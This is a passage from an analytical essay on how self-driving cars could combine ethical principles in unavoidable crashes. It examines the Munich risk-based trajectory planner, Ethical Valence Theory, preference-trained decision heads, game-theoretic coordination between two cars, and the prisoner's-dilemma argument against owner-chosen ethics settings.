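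In a 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for unavoidable crashes. The car must obey the traffic code and may not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. For example, it may never drive on the pavement. Of the remaining manoeuvres, it chooses the one that minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that everyone else's expected harm stays below a danger threshold. If no manoeuvre keeps everyone below the threshold, the car uses a ranking of whose safety matters most. In the cyclist case, the ban on endangering outsiders would rule out the minibus, which maximin favours. The chapter gives no value for the threshold because the detailed crash data needed to set one are mostly in private databases.

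### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp in Munich, describes the most detailed attempt to combine principles in working software. Their planner uses all three methods. It runs all the time, so the same principles also affect how much room the car gives a cyclist on an ordinary street.

At each time step the planner generates many possible paths and estimates a risk for every road user on each one. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with a spread of uncertainty around the most likely route. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on the chance of a serious injury:

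Harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Δv is the sudden change in a person's speed, which equals the speed at which the two parties collide multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car at 36 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The formula leaves out age and sex. Geisslinger and colleagues also deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

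The planner then sorts the paths into four levels, in a strict order:

1. valid paths
2. paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk
3. paths that lead to a collision
4. paths that the car physically cannot follow

The planner always chooses a path from the best level available. For example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the maximum acceptable risk. The planner weighs risk against comfort and progress towards the destination when choosing among valid paths. If there are none, it uses only risk to choose.

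The weighted sum comes in at this last stage. With b, e and m as the weights, the 2022 preprint of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the cost of risk as:

Cost = b × Bayes + e × Equality + m × Maximin − b × Responsibility

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bayes | The average risk across all road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
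| Maximin | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | Each person's risk times their share of responsibility for the danger (from 0 to just under 1), added up |

Because the responsibility term has a minus sign, the car gives less weight to the risk to someone who caused the danger. To determine who caused it, the planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. A cyclist who collides with the car outside that area has probably broken a rule. The planner also always assigns motor vehicles a little responsibility because of their mass.

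The printed formula mistakenly divides the Bayes term, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. If there are four road users and one has a responsibility of 0.5, that person's risk is multiplied by 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 in the cost, so the car would lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the opposite. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would fix the error.

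According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these may directly oppose each other. Disagreement between principles isn't a fault in itself, since the weights exist to settle it. But the equality term has a deeper problem, because adding it to the others can lead the car to choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose one path gives the occupant a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.05, and another gives both of them 0.05, with the same greatest possible harm. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms add up to 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 for the first path and 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 for the second, so on risk alone the car takes the second. Leaving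 responsibility aside, a designer can prevent this by giving the Bayes term more than twice the weight of the equality term.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

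In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish planners, which both took account of risk, lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car itself faced similar risks under both. Other road users faced clearly lower risks under the ethical planner, especially vulnerable ones such as pedestrians and cyclists. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than people in cars, because they suffer more in any collision.

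The team also added up the harm from accidents in the simulations. This broadly confirmed the pattern, except that harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They may be right, but accident harm is a harder test than estimated risk, because a planner that minimises a risk estimate will nearly always do well when judged by that same estimate. The results show that the planner redistributes estimated risk as its designers intended, but they are only weak evidence that it would reduce injuries to other people. The university said that all validation so far had been in simulation and that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow (TUM, 2023).

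Another difficulty, which Tolksdorf and colleagues raise, is that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have planned exactly what it will do, but the other driver doesn't know the plan. They say the Munich planner accounts for none of these differences. This is unfair about severity, since the planner's harm formula already treats cyclists and cars differently. The criticism is reasonable about uncertainty, because the planner considers only how well the car can predict others and not how well they can predict the car.

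Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner can minimise the car's risk (egoistic), the risk as it appears from other road users' positions (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). In 683 scenarios, the collective setting gave the car 7 to 9% more risk than the egoistic one and gave each of the other road users 8 to 22% less. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. The collective setting therefore had the lowest total risk of the three. However, the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car, and those road users did not react to it.

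### Claims of different strength

A weighted sum can let many small risks outweigh one person's large risk. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Ethical Valence Theory to try to avoid this. Under this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs its passengers' claims against other people's.

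The paper works through two profiles. Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers as long as the risk to people with a higher valence is not severe. A risk counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds about 28 km/h for a head-on collision between vehicles or 25 km/h for a pedestrian. For vehicles, the chance of a serious injury reaches 10% at roughly that threshold.

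In the worked example, a car carrying one young person and two adults can hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the two people in the other car, one young and one old. The profiles give these results:

| Profile | Car travelling at 27 km/h | Car travelling at 54 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Threshold egoism | Pedestrian | Wall |

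At 27 km/h, hitting the wall would change the passengers' speed by about 22 km/h, which is below the limit, so the altruistic car hits the wall to spare the pedestrian. At 54 km/h, the change would be about 51 km/h, so the altruistic car hits the pedestrian to protect its passengers. The egoistic car does the reverse, hitting the pedestrian at the lower speed, when her injuries would probably not be severe, and driving its three passengers into the wall at the higher speed.

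Each profile is defensible as a rule about thresholds, but the names are as misleading as the Sheffield team's "altruism". The altruistic car stops protecting the pedestrian when she is most likely to die. Because of the thresholds, a small difference in speed can also change whom the car protects. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching entirely from one party to the other may seem extreme, and that many compromises are possible.

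The valences in the example rank people partly by age. The paper notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions by personal features, and suggests ranking people by how vulnerable their type of road user is instead. This could change the result, because without age the people in the other car would rank equally with the car's own passengers. At 54 km/h, the pedestrian's expected harm is the same whether the car hits the wall or the other car. If the egoistic car broke the tie in its passengers' favour, as the altruistic procedure does, it would hit the other car.

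The 2020 theory does not allow the car to add up different people's claims, but one decision rule in the 2023 chapter does. Under that rule, the car multiplies each person's expected harm by a weight based on valence and chooses the action with the smallest total. A designer who adopts the Ethical Valence Theory therefore still has to choose how to combine the claims.

### Learning principles from human feedback

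Designers could also train a car on people's judgements instead of writing down the weights. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and used a rulebook to label each one with the correct answer under two theories. The utilitarian answer was the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer, which they based on the duty never to use a person merely as a means, was always to stay on course. This is a crude version of Kant, since it forbids the car to swerve even into an empty lane. The two answers differed in 140 of the 200 scenarios.

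Two college students with no training in ethics then compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A reward model learned to score outcomes so that a bigger gap between two scores meant the students were more likely to prefer the higher-scoring outcome. The driving policy was trained on a combination of this learned reward (70%) and fixed safety rules (30%).

The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training worked, because a program that ignored the scenario would score just as well. The utilitarian version gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team replaced the human feedback with a direct reward for the correct behaviour, this version's accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

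Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the model accurately learned these preferences. They report that it chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties in about half of the scenarios. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The utilitarian labels count only pedestrians, so sacrificing the car's occupants could be a mistake only if another manoeuvre would have hit fewer pedestrians. The trained model also swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. A dislike of intervening should discourage both equally. They also describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences, which seems a more likely explanation with only two raters.

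The experiment shows that a car trained on human preferences may not follow the theory its designers had in mind. Someone also still had to choose the weights, 70% and 30%.

### Who sets the weights, and on what scale?

Geisslinger and colleagues do not set values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They think all road users should agree on these values, but accept that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. They planned to start by asking people about them in user studies.

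In *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024) used a survey to calculate how much weight a car should give to five factors: whether the victims are human, how badly they would be hurt, whether they obeyed traffic law, how many there are and how old they are. They collected 1,006 questionnaires about crash dilemmas and took the majority's answer to each as correct. In one dilemma, 86% of respondents would rather spare an old woman crossing on a green light than a girl crossing on red. The researchers calculated the weights from 84 of the dilemmas.

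The calculation involves more judgement than it appears to. Liu and colleagues tried two versions on the same dilemmas. Their formula gives the number of people about 20% of the total weight in one version and about 10% in the other. Both versions give more weight to factors that vary more from one dilemma to the next, so the researchers who wrote the dilemmas also influenced the weights. A planner like the Munich one would apply its weights to every lane change, but *Goodness behind a wheel* points out that most studies of moral judgement about self-driving cars have asked about sacrificial dilemmas and few about everyday traffic.

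Even with agreed weights, the principles need a common scale. The Munich planner expresses every term as a number between 0 and 1, but the terms measure different things. If a path has a 1% chance of a collision that would cause a harm of 0.5, its risk is 0.005. The maximin term ignores probability, so with γ = 1 it is 0.5, a hundred times larger. With equal weights, the maximin term would then determine almost every choice. Raising γ to about 7.6 reduces the term to 0.005, but for a collision with a harm of 0.9 and the same 1% chance, it would still be about 50 times the risk. Choosing γ is therefore another moral decision, although it looks technical.

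Some principles can't be expressed as weights. A weighted sum can't guarantee that a car never drives onto the pavement, because it can only assign a high penalty to doing so, and a large enough benefit elsewhere will outweigh that penalty. Anyone who regards the pavement as off limits should write that as a prohibition and use weights only for differences of degree. The Munich planner's structure could accommodate this, since it applies levels first and weights second.

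### Would cars that combine principles behave alike?

Two cars can combine the same principles but act differently because they weight them differently. In the cyclist case, a car with a weight of 2.4 on the highest risk would strike the lorry, and a car with a weight of 2.6 would swerve into the minibus.

Makers may combine different principles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a driving policy whose "ethical mode" uses the Bayes and equality terms. The Munich planner uses those two plus maximin and responsibility. Tolksdorf and colleagues average the car's risk with everyone else's. A maker using any of these three approaches could fairly advertise a car that balances the interests of everyone on the road.

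Combining principles may make different cars' choices more similar, since it avoids the most extreme ones, such as accepting any amount of harm to others for a tiny benefit to the occupant. But it also makes each car harder to predict. Other road users can roughly predict what a purely self-protective car will do. To predict a car that combines principles, they would need to know the weight it gives each principle, the limits it applies and its risk estimates, and its choice could change from one second to the next as those estimates change.

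## What happens when two cars with different principles meet in one crash?

In the tunnel and fallen-cyclist cases, only one self-driving car was choosing what to do, so it could estimate and compare the risks of each manoeuvre on its own. Two self-driving cars heading for the same crash can't do this separately, because the result of each car's manoeuvre depends on what the other car does, and that depends partly on the other car's ethics setting.

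*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, by Pavel Naumov and Rui-Jie Yew, uses a small example of such a crash to illustrate a point in formal logic. The example is simple enough to work out what cars with different ethics settings would do in it.

### Two cars, two buses and four pedestrians

Four pedestrians are stuck in the middle of a busy four-lane highway. Self-driving cars a and b are heading toward them and cannot stop in time. Each car can pull left, drive straight on or pull right. If they pull right, car a would hit bus c and car b would hit bus d. The table shows who dies in each case.

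| | Car b goes left | Car b goes straight | Car b goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car a goes left** | The pedestrians | Occupants of both cars | Occupants of car b, some in bus d |
| **Car a goes straight** | Occupants of both cars | The pedestrians | Occupants of car b, some in bus d |
| **Car a goes right** | Occupants of car a, some in bus c | Occupants of car a, some in bus c | Occupants of both cars, some in both buses |

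If both cars go left, or both go straight, they pass each other in different lanes and kill the pedestrians. If one goes left and the other straight, they collide head-on in the same lane, and the pedestrians survive. The pedestrians also survive if one car hits a bus and the other drives on. Naumov and Yew don't explain why, but the table makes sense if the pedestrians can escape into a lane no car is using.

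Naumov and Yew define a dilemma between several outcomes as a situation in which every action open to a person makes a particular one of them certain, and no shorter list of outcomes would cover all her actions. If one lever kills Alice and another kills Bob, the person choosing between them faces a dilemma. If a third lever kills one of the two at random, she doesn't, because she can avoid deciding who dies.

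Car a can turn left, go straight or turn right, but its dilemma has only two sides. If it turns right, its own occupants and some people in bus c will certainly die. If it turns left or goes straight, it is certain only that either the pedestrians will die, the cars will collide or car b will hit bus d. Car b faces the mirror image of this dilemma.

Naumov and Yew then limit what a car will sacrifice. They give each action a score for what it sacrifices, and the car may not take an action that scores above its limit. Under the self-protective rule they took from Mercedes, only certain deaths among the car's own occupants count toward the score, and the limit is zero.

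If car a is self-protective, it can no longer turn right, so it has no dilemma. This also changes car b's dilemma, even though car b itself is unchanged. Before, if car b didn't hit a bus, there was some chance that car a would, which would have saved both the pedestrians and car b's occupants. Now car b has to choose between hitting bus d and taking a gamble in which either the pedestrians or the occupants of both cars die.

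### Four pairings

To compare the pairings, suppose that each car carries one person and that hitting a bus kills one of its passengers. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Naumov and Yew. If the cars make matching moves, four people die. These are the four pedestrians if both cars go left or straight, or one person in each of the four vehicles if both turn right. Every other combination kills two people.

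| Pairing | Moves | Deaths | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical harm-minimising cars making the same fixed choice | Both left, both straight or both right | 4 | The pedestrians, or one person in each vehicle |
| Two harm-minimising cars that coordinate | Any two different moves | 2 | Both cars' occupants, or one occupant and one bus passenger |
| Two self-protective cars that coordinate | Both left or both straight | 4 | The pedestrians |
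| Self-protective car a and harm-minimising car b, without coordination | Car a left or straight at even odds, car b right | 2 | Car b's occupant and one passenger in bus d |

The two identical harm-minimising cars get the worst result because their principle doesn't determine which move to make. For each of car a's three moves, four people die if car b makes the same move and two die otherwise. Without information about car b, the three moves look equally good, so the software needs a tie-breaker. If both cars run the same software, they break the tie the same way, make the same move and kill four people. If each chose at random instead, they would match one time in three, and the average would be about 2.7 deaths, compared with two if they coordinated.

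If the two self-protective cars coordinate, the average number of deaths rises from three to four. Without coordination, each might go left or straight at even odds. Half the time they would pass each other and kill the four pedestrians, and half the time they would collide and kill both occupants. With coordination, they always pass each other and kill the pedestrians. Each occupant's risk of death falls from 50% to zero, and each pedestrian's rises from 50% to 100%.

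In the mixed pair, car a goes left or straight at even odds. If car b also goes left or straight, it has an equal chance of causing four deaths or two, an average of three. Turning right kills two people whichever lane car a takes, so a harm-minimising car b turns right. Going left or straight never does better than this, whatever car a's odds. If car a goes left with probability p, the expected deaths are 2 + 2p when car b goes left and 4 − 2p when it goes straight, and neither is ever below two. The only stable result, where neither car could do better by its own principle by changing only its own move, is for car b to hit the bus and car a to drive on.

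Two cars with the same principle share an aim, but they may still have no way to decide which car makes which move. When car a is self-protective and car b is less selfish, they can coordinate without exchanging a message, because car a will never turn right and car b can plan around that. Two people die, the fewest possible with any pairing, but one of them is always car b's occupant, because car b is less selfish. Car a's occupant is certain to survive, but would have faced a 50% risk of death beside another self-protective car without coordination.

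Other mixed pairs do worse, so a difference in principles doesn't generally save lives. A maximin car b would not hit the bus, because that would make two deaths certain, while the gamble exposes nobody to more than a 50% risk. The average would then be three deaths, and car a's occupant would share the risk. If car b always kept to its lane, a self-protective car a that recognised this would also go straight, and the four pedestrians would die.

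If car b minimises harm, its choice also depends on how many people would die on the bus. If k people would die there, turning right kills 1 + k in total, while the gamble kills three on average. Car b turns right if one person on the bus would die, is indifferent if two would, and takes the gamble if three or more would.

### Deciding alone or together

When two cars coordinate, an ethics setting could restrict either each car's own move or the plan the cars make together.

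Naumov and Yew consider two self-protective cars that decide jointly. If the limit on sacrifice applies to the joint plan, the cars may not agree to anything that kills one of their occupants, so they must both go left or both go straight, and the pedestrians die. If the limit applies only to each car's own move, the cars may also agree that car a goes straight and car b goes left, which causes a head-on collision that is certain to kill both occupants. The limit allows this because neither car's move, taken alone, is certain to kill its own occupant. Car a's occupant might survive going straight, for example, because car b might go straight too.

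Naumov and Yew think the Mercedes policy applied to individual cars. They point out that if it covered the company's whole fleet, the fleet might sacrifice one customer to save two in another car, which would hardly fit a promise to save the person inside. Their reading is reasonable, but it allows a self-protective car to follow a plan that is certain to kill its passenger.

The loophole exists because the rule forbids only moves that are certain to kill. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) uses a test with a similar weakness. In its example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. The paper concludes that the driver should brake, since braking might not cause a rear-end crash, whereas not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. The conclusion seems right, but the test would give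 the same answer if a fatal rear-end crash were 99% likely. A rule based on expected harm avoids this weakness. Once car b has agreed to go left, going straight carries a 100% risk for car a's occupant, so a self-protective car should refuse.

Joint decisions also affect who is to blame. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) defines a group as blameable for an outcome if it happened and the group could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Suppose two identical harm-minimising cars crash and kill four people. Neither car alone could have guaranteed fewer deaths, because the other could have matched any of its moves, but together they could have limited the deaths to two. By this definition, the pair is to blame for the two extra deaths, though neither car is individually.

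An investigator who examined one car at a time might therefore find nothing wrong with either. The fault would lie in the lack of any arrangement between the cars, which suggests that the makers and regulators who could have provided one are responsible. But Cao and Naumov's definition can't divide the blame among them, because under their axioms any group that contains a blameable group is also blameable.

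Cao and Naumov also grade blame by the sacrifice that prevention would have required, on the idea that people deserve less blame for failing to make a large sacrifice. They calculate a group's sacrifice by adding up the costs of its members' separate actions. Suppose two self-protective cars, with the costs Naumov and Yew assign, both go straight and kill the pedestrians. The pair could have prevented this by having car b go left. Each car's action in that plan has a cost of zero, so the pair's sacrifice is zero, even though both occupants would have died. A measure of joint blame needs to count the cost of the whole plan.

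### What one car can know about the other

In the mixed pair, car b only needed to know that car a wouldn't turn right, not which lane it would take. Even that may be hard to find out, because an ethics setting isn't visible from outside. The make of a car might give a clue, but two identical cars could have different settings if their owners choose them.

Car a could announce its plans, but it is self-protective, and its occupant is safest when car b can't predict which of the two lanes car a will take. If car a announces that it will go straight, car b can limit the deaths to two by either hitting the bus or going left into car a. Car b minimises harm, so it has no reason to prefer the bus. If hitting the bus would kill two passengers instead of one, car b would choose the head-on collision with car a.

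More information can also give a car a harder choice. Naumov and Yew say that someone who can't tell which of her actions will kill whom doesn't face a dilemma, since she isn't consciously choosing between the victims. If car a learns that car b will go straight, each of its moves has a known result: going left kills both occupants, going straight kills the pedestrians, and turning right kills its own occupant and a bus passenger. Its two-way dilemma has become a three-way one. A maker could spare its cars such dilemmas by withholding information from them, which is a good reason not to judge a design by how few of them its cars face.

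*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) models each road user as having goals, possible actions and beliefs that may be wrong. It distinguishes actual conflicts from those that road users only believe they have, where some joint plan would satisfy everyone's goals. In the opening example, two vehicles reach a narrowing road at the same time. Both want to proceed without colliding, so they need to agree on who yields. One way to resolve a conflict is for the road users to tell each other what they believe.

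The two harm-minimising cars only believe they are in conflict, since any two different moves would achieve both cars' aims. If hitting a bus kills one passenger, the conflicts in the other pairings are also only believed. Two self-protective cars both achieve their aims by killing the pedestrians, and the mixed pair both achieve theirs when car b hits the bus. The cars' aims can agree completely because the pedestrians and bus passengers are not parties to that agreement. If hitting a bus killed two passengers, the mixed pair's conflict would become real, because the plan with the fewest deaths would be the head-on collision, which kills the person car a is meant to protect.

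Rakow and colleagues recommend that developers use simulations to find such conflicts before release, discuss them with the people affected, and then revise the car's goals. This gives developers time to work through a conflict that the cars might otherwise have less than a second to resolve in a crash. It would work best if companies simulated their cars together, because a developer that tests only its own software won't see what happens when its car meets one with different principles.

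### Drivers of unequal altruism

Research on ordinary driving also considers how two similar cars can get in each other's way. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) studied a car that comes up behind a parked fire truck while a second car drives beside the first in the next lane. The first car can cut in ahead of the second or drop back and merge behind it. The second can continue or slow down to make room. Each car gets a reward of 1 for going first and 0 for letting the other go first. If both try to go first or both give way, the outcome is bad for both.

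Many planners treat an encounter between two cars as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. This gives a clear answer as long as the cars agree on who leads, but they can't settle that without communicating. If both assume they lead, they go for the same gap, and if both assume they follow, they both hold back. Geary and colleagues call this "conflict".

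In simulations of the lane change from a range of starting positions, cars that agreed finished in an average of 6.25 seconds with the merging car ahead and 4.87 seconds with it behind. When both pushed forward, they almost always failed to finish safely, and when both yielded, they didn't finish within the ten-second limit.

Geary and colleagues then gave each driver an altruism value, α, between 0 and 1:

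Effective reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × the other driver's reward

This has the same form as the ethical knob, with 1 − α as the weight on oneself. In the lane change, a driver with α below 0.5 pushes ahead and a driver with α above 0.5 yields. Two selfish drivers therefore clash, as do two very altruistic ones, but a selfish driver and a very altruistic one will settle who goes first. Drivers with different values of α can still clash. For example, drivers with values of 0.1 and 0.4 will both push ahead, because both values are below 0.5.

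If every combination of values is equally likely, half of all pairs conflict. Geary and colleagues call this proportion the Area of Conflict. Without altruism in the model, it is 1. They reduce it further with "augmented altruism", in which each driver also takes account of the other's altruism, β:

Effective reward = [(1 − α) × own reward + α(1 − β) × the other driver's reward] ÷ (1 − αβ)

The Area of Conflict in the lane change is then about 0.386. Geary and colleagues present this as an improvement, but the formula also changes the kind of conflict that remains. If two drivers both have a value of 0.6, both yield under the simpler formula. Under the augmented one, each values going first at 0.625 and letting the other go first at 0.375, so both push ahead. With these rewards, the augmented formula never makes both drivers yield. All the remaining conflict comes from both pushing ahead,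 which happens in 38.6% of pairs, compared with 25% under the simpler formula. The Area of Conflict counts both drivers yielding and both pushing ahead as equally bad, although only the second is likely to injure anyone.

Geary and colleagues also ran experiments in which 11 people used a keyboard to drive a simulated car beside an automated one, for more than 1,400 runs. When participants were told to drive as if in a rush and the automated car was also aggressive, the two cars crashed. In a later test, the researchers told participants that the automated car was more or less aggressive than they were, but it behaved the same way each time. People merged behind it when they thought it was more aggressive and ahead of it when they thought it was less. The sample was small and nobody was in danger, but the results suggest that a car's reputation can affect who gives way to it. The experiments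 involved lane changes, and a car might rank its options differently when someone is about to die.

### Letting one car decide for all

One way to prevent a clash is to put a single car in charge. In *Systems Modelling and Ethical Decision Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, Pickering (2020) designed a system in which cars that are about to crash exchange their estimated masses and speeds by vehicle-to-vehicle communication. The heaviest car becomes the "host" and can send the others steering instructions. *Model-to-Decision Approach for Autonomous Vehicle Convoy Collision Ethics* (Pickering, Ashman and colleagues, 2018) covers cars in convoy on a three-lane highway, where one car must hit one of three vehicles ahead. It uses a mathematical model of the collisions to find the choice that causes the least injury or loss of life.

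In the 2020 thesis, car a has to hit either car b or car c. The system estimates how far each car's structure would crumple and how sharply the occupants' heads and chests would accelerate, then converts the results into a score for the injuries. Pickering compared three rules for the host:

| Host's rule | What the host does | Injury score, first example | Injury score, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
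| Utilitarian | Chooses the crash with the lowest total score | 40.3 | 26.0 |
| Deontological | Leaves every car on its existing course | 97.6 | 26.0 |
| Selfish | Makes the other two cars hit each other | 97.6 | 3,443.1 |

In the first example, car c is the host. It carries three people at 28 mph, while car b carries two at 37 mph. A utilitarian host directs car a into itself because the slower crash is less severe, even though it involves more people. A selfish host directs car a into car b. In the second example, the selfish rule makes car a, with one occupant, hit car c, which has five. Pickering left out an altruistic rule, arguing that altruism made little sense in a three-car crash. But a host that took the impact itself to spare the occupants of the other two cars would seem altruistic, and the utilitarian host in the first example spares car b's occupants this way.

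The scores depend heavily on how Pickering converts injuries into numbers. Pickering assigns the five levels of severity values of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, then multiplies by the number of people in the car. One person at the highest level therefore counts as much as 25 people at the next level or 400 at the middle one. Using such a steep scale is a moral choice, which could be defended because the worst injuries kill. A flatter scale might change which car the host picks.

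The system can also stiffen or soften a car's crumple zones before impact. In the second example's selfish crash, stiffening cut the score for the five people in car a's counterpart, car c, from 2,511.8 to 1,381.8 and raised the score for the one person in car a from 931.3 to 6,964.6. Pickering notes that this effectively sacrifices car a's occupant. Stiffening also more than doubled the total score, because the controller was set to limit how far the cars crumpled rather than to minimise injuries. Two cars' principles could therefore call for the same steering but different choices about who should absorb the impact.

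Letting one car, the host, choose every car's move solves the coordination problem, but in a mixed fleet it also applies the host's ethics setting to all of them. A self-protective host could order two harm-minimising cars to crash into each other. Making the heaviest car the host worsens this problem. Mass is easy to compare and will usually break a tie, but the heavier car in a two-car collision undergoes the smaller change in speed, so this rule tends to give the decision to the car whose occupants face the least risk.

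It also assumes that the other cars will obey. A car set to protect its own occupants would have to override that setting to accept an order to crash, and its maker might not build it to do so. If communication fails, Pickering would have the car identify the other vehicle's make and model by camera and measure its relative speed. The car could use this information to estimate roughly how severe the crash will be, but not to predict what the other car will do.

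### What vehicle-to-vehicle communication could change

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, argued that the ethical debate had focused too much on single cars. They called for a "system level" analysis that covers how self-driving cars affect one another and how makers, regulators, police and the public deal with them. In one of their examples, a Tesla is trying to leave a highway and a Waymo to join it. They are exactly side by side in heavy traffic, each blocking the other, so one needs priority to avoid a deadlock.

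Borenstein and colleagues ask who would decide on the priority, whether every car would have to accept it, and whether it would bind human drivers too. They also ask what information cars should broadcast, who would set the standards, how to certify that the messages are reliable, and how to keep hackers out. They think it very unlikely that competing companies would voluntarily agree on standards at an early stage. Linking cars could also create new kinds of failure, because a fault in one part of a tightly connected system can spread before anyone understands it.

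Their article leaves most of its questions unanswered, but the game with four pedestrians helps with some of them. For instance, broadcasting position and speed would not be enough, because two harm-minimising cars could know each other's position exactly and still make the same move. They need to exchange intended moves or share a rule that assigns them different ones.

Cars might not need a radio to follow such a rule if every maker agreed that, in a tie, the car heading north goes straight and the car heading south goes left. Kim and colleagues hold that a reason for acting must still work if everyone with the same reason acts on it. Their example of a reason that fails is an ambulance using its siren on every trip to save time, because drivers would start to ignore sirens if all ambulances did this. "Go left, because the other car will go straight" also fails, because if both cars follow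 it, neither goes straight. The rule about north and south passes because each car can follow it while relying on the other to do the same.

In this game, however, that rule requires the cars to collide head-on. Two harm-minimising cars would follow it because the collision kills two people but saves four. A self-protective car that expected the other to comply would break the rule and make the same move as the other car, so the cars would pass each other and the pedestrians would die.

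The same problem limits how much messages can help a mixed pair. Suppose self-protective car a announces that it will go straight. If harm-minimising car b responds by going left to meet it, car a can switch to the left at the last moment and save its occupant. Its maker therefore has a reason to program it to send misleading messages. Unless something makes the announcement binding, car b does best to ignore it and hit the bus, as it would have done without communication. Two harm-minimising cars can trust each other's messages without enforcement, because neither gains by misleading the other.

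## Does free choice of principle leave everyone worse off?

In the case with four pedestrians, the self-protective car's occupant was certain to survive when the other car was harm-minimising, because the other car made the sacrifice. Owners who can choose their car's ethics setting may want that advantage. Gogoll and Müller argue that free choice would therefore create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better with a selfish setting whatever others choose, but everyone is worse off if all choose it than if none do.

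### From free choice to a common rule

The argument begins with a presumption in favour of choice. People disagree about what a car should do in an unavoidable crash, and liberal societies normally leave disputed moral questions to individuals. A personal ethics setting would extend this practice to cars. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, set out how Gogoll and Müller then turn against it:

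1. Suppose, for simplicity, that owners are either selfish or moral and that a car can either protect its occupants or minimise harm.
2. Selfish owners choose self-protection, because it usually gives them a better chance of survival whatever the other cars do.
3. Moral owners would accept a sacrifice for the greater good, but not if others exploit it. As selfish settings spread, they switch too.
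4. Once every car is self-protective, each person is worse off than if every car minimised harm.
5. Even selfish people would therefore prefer a law that had imposed harm minimisation from the start.

Free choice of principle would lead to a world in which "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number", a phrase Bracanović quotes from Gogoll and Müller.

The argument for harm minimisation as the common rule is based on probability. People don't know what position they will be in during a future crash, so each person should treat every position as equally likely and pick the rule that gives her the best odds. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the argument, gives the argument's example of three people in two cars, where a harm-minimising rule leads to one expected death and selfish settings lead to 1.5.

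These figures follow if one car carries one person, the other carries two, and everyone in one of the cars must die. Under harm minimisation, the person travelling alone always dies. With selfish settings, the outcome depends on which car decides. If each car is equally likely to decide, one person dies half the time and two die the other half. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three therefore has a one in three risk of death under the common rule and a one in two risk under free choice.

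### What each choice costs

Suppose that everyone has a self-driving car and that, at some low yearly rate d, each person's car must either sacrifice her or kill two people in other cars. This example, which is separate from Gogoll and Müller's own, shows why everyone is worse off if all cars protect their owners than if all cars sacrifice them, but it doesn't explain why an individual owner would choose a selfish car.

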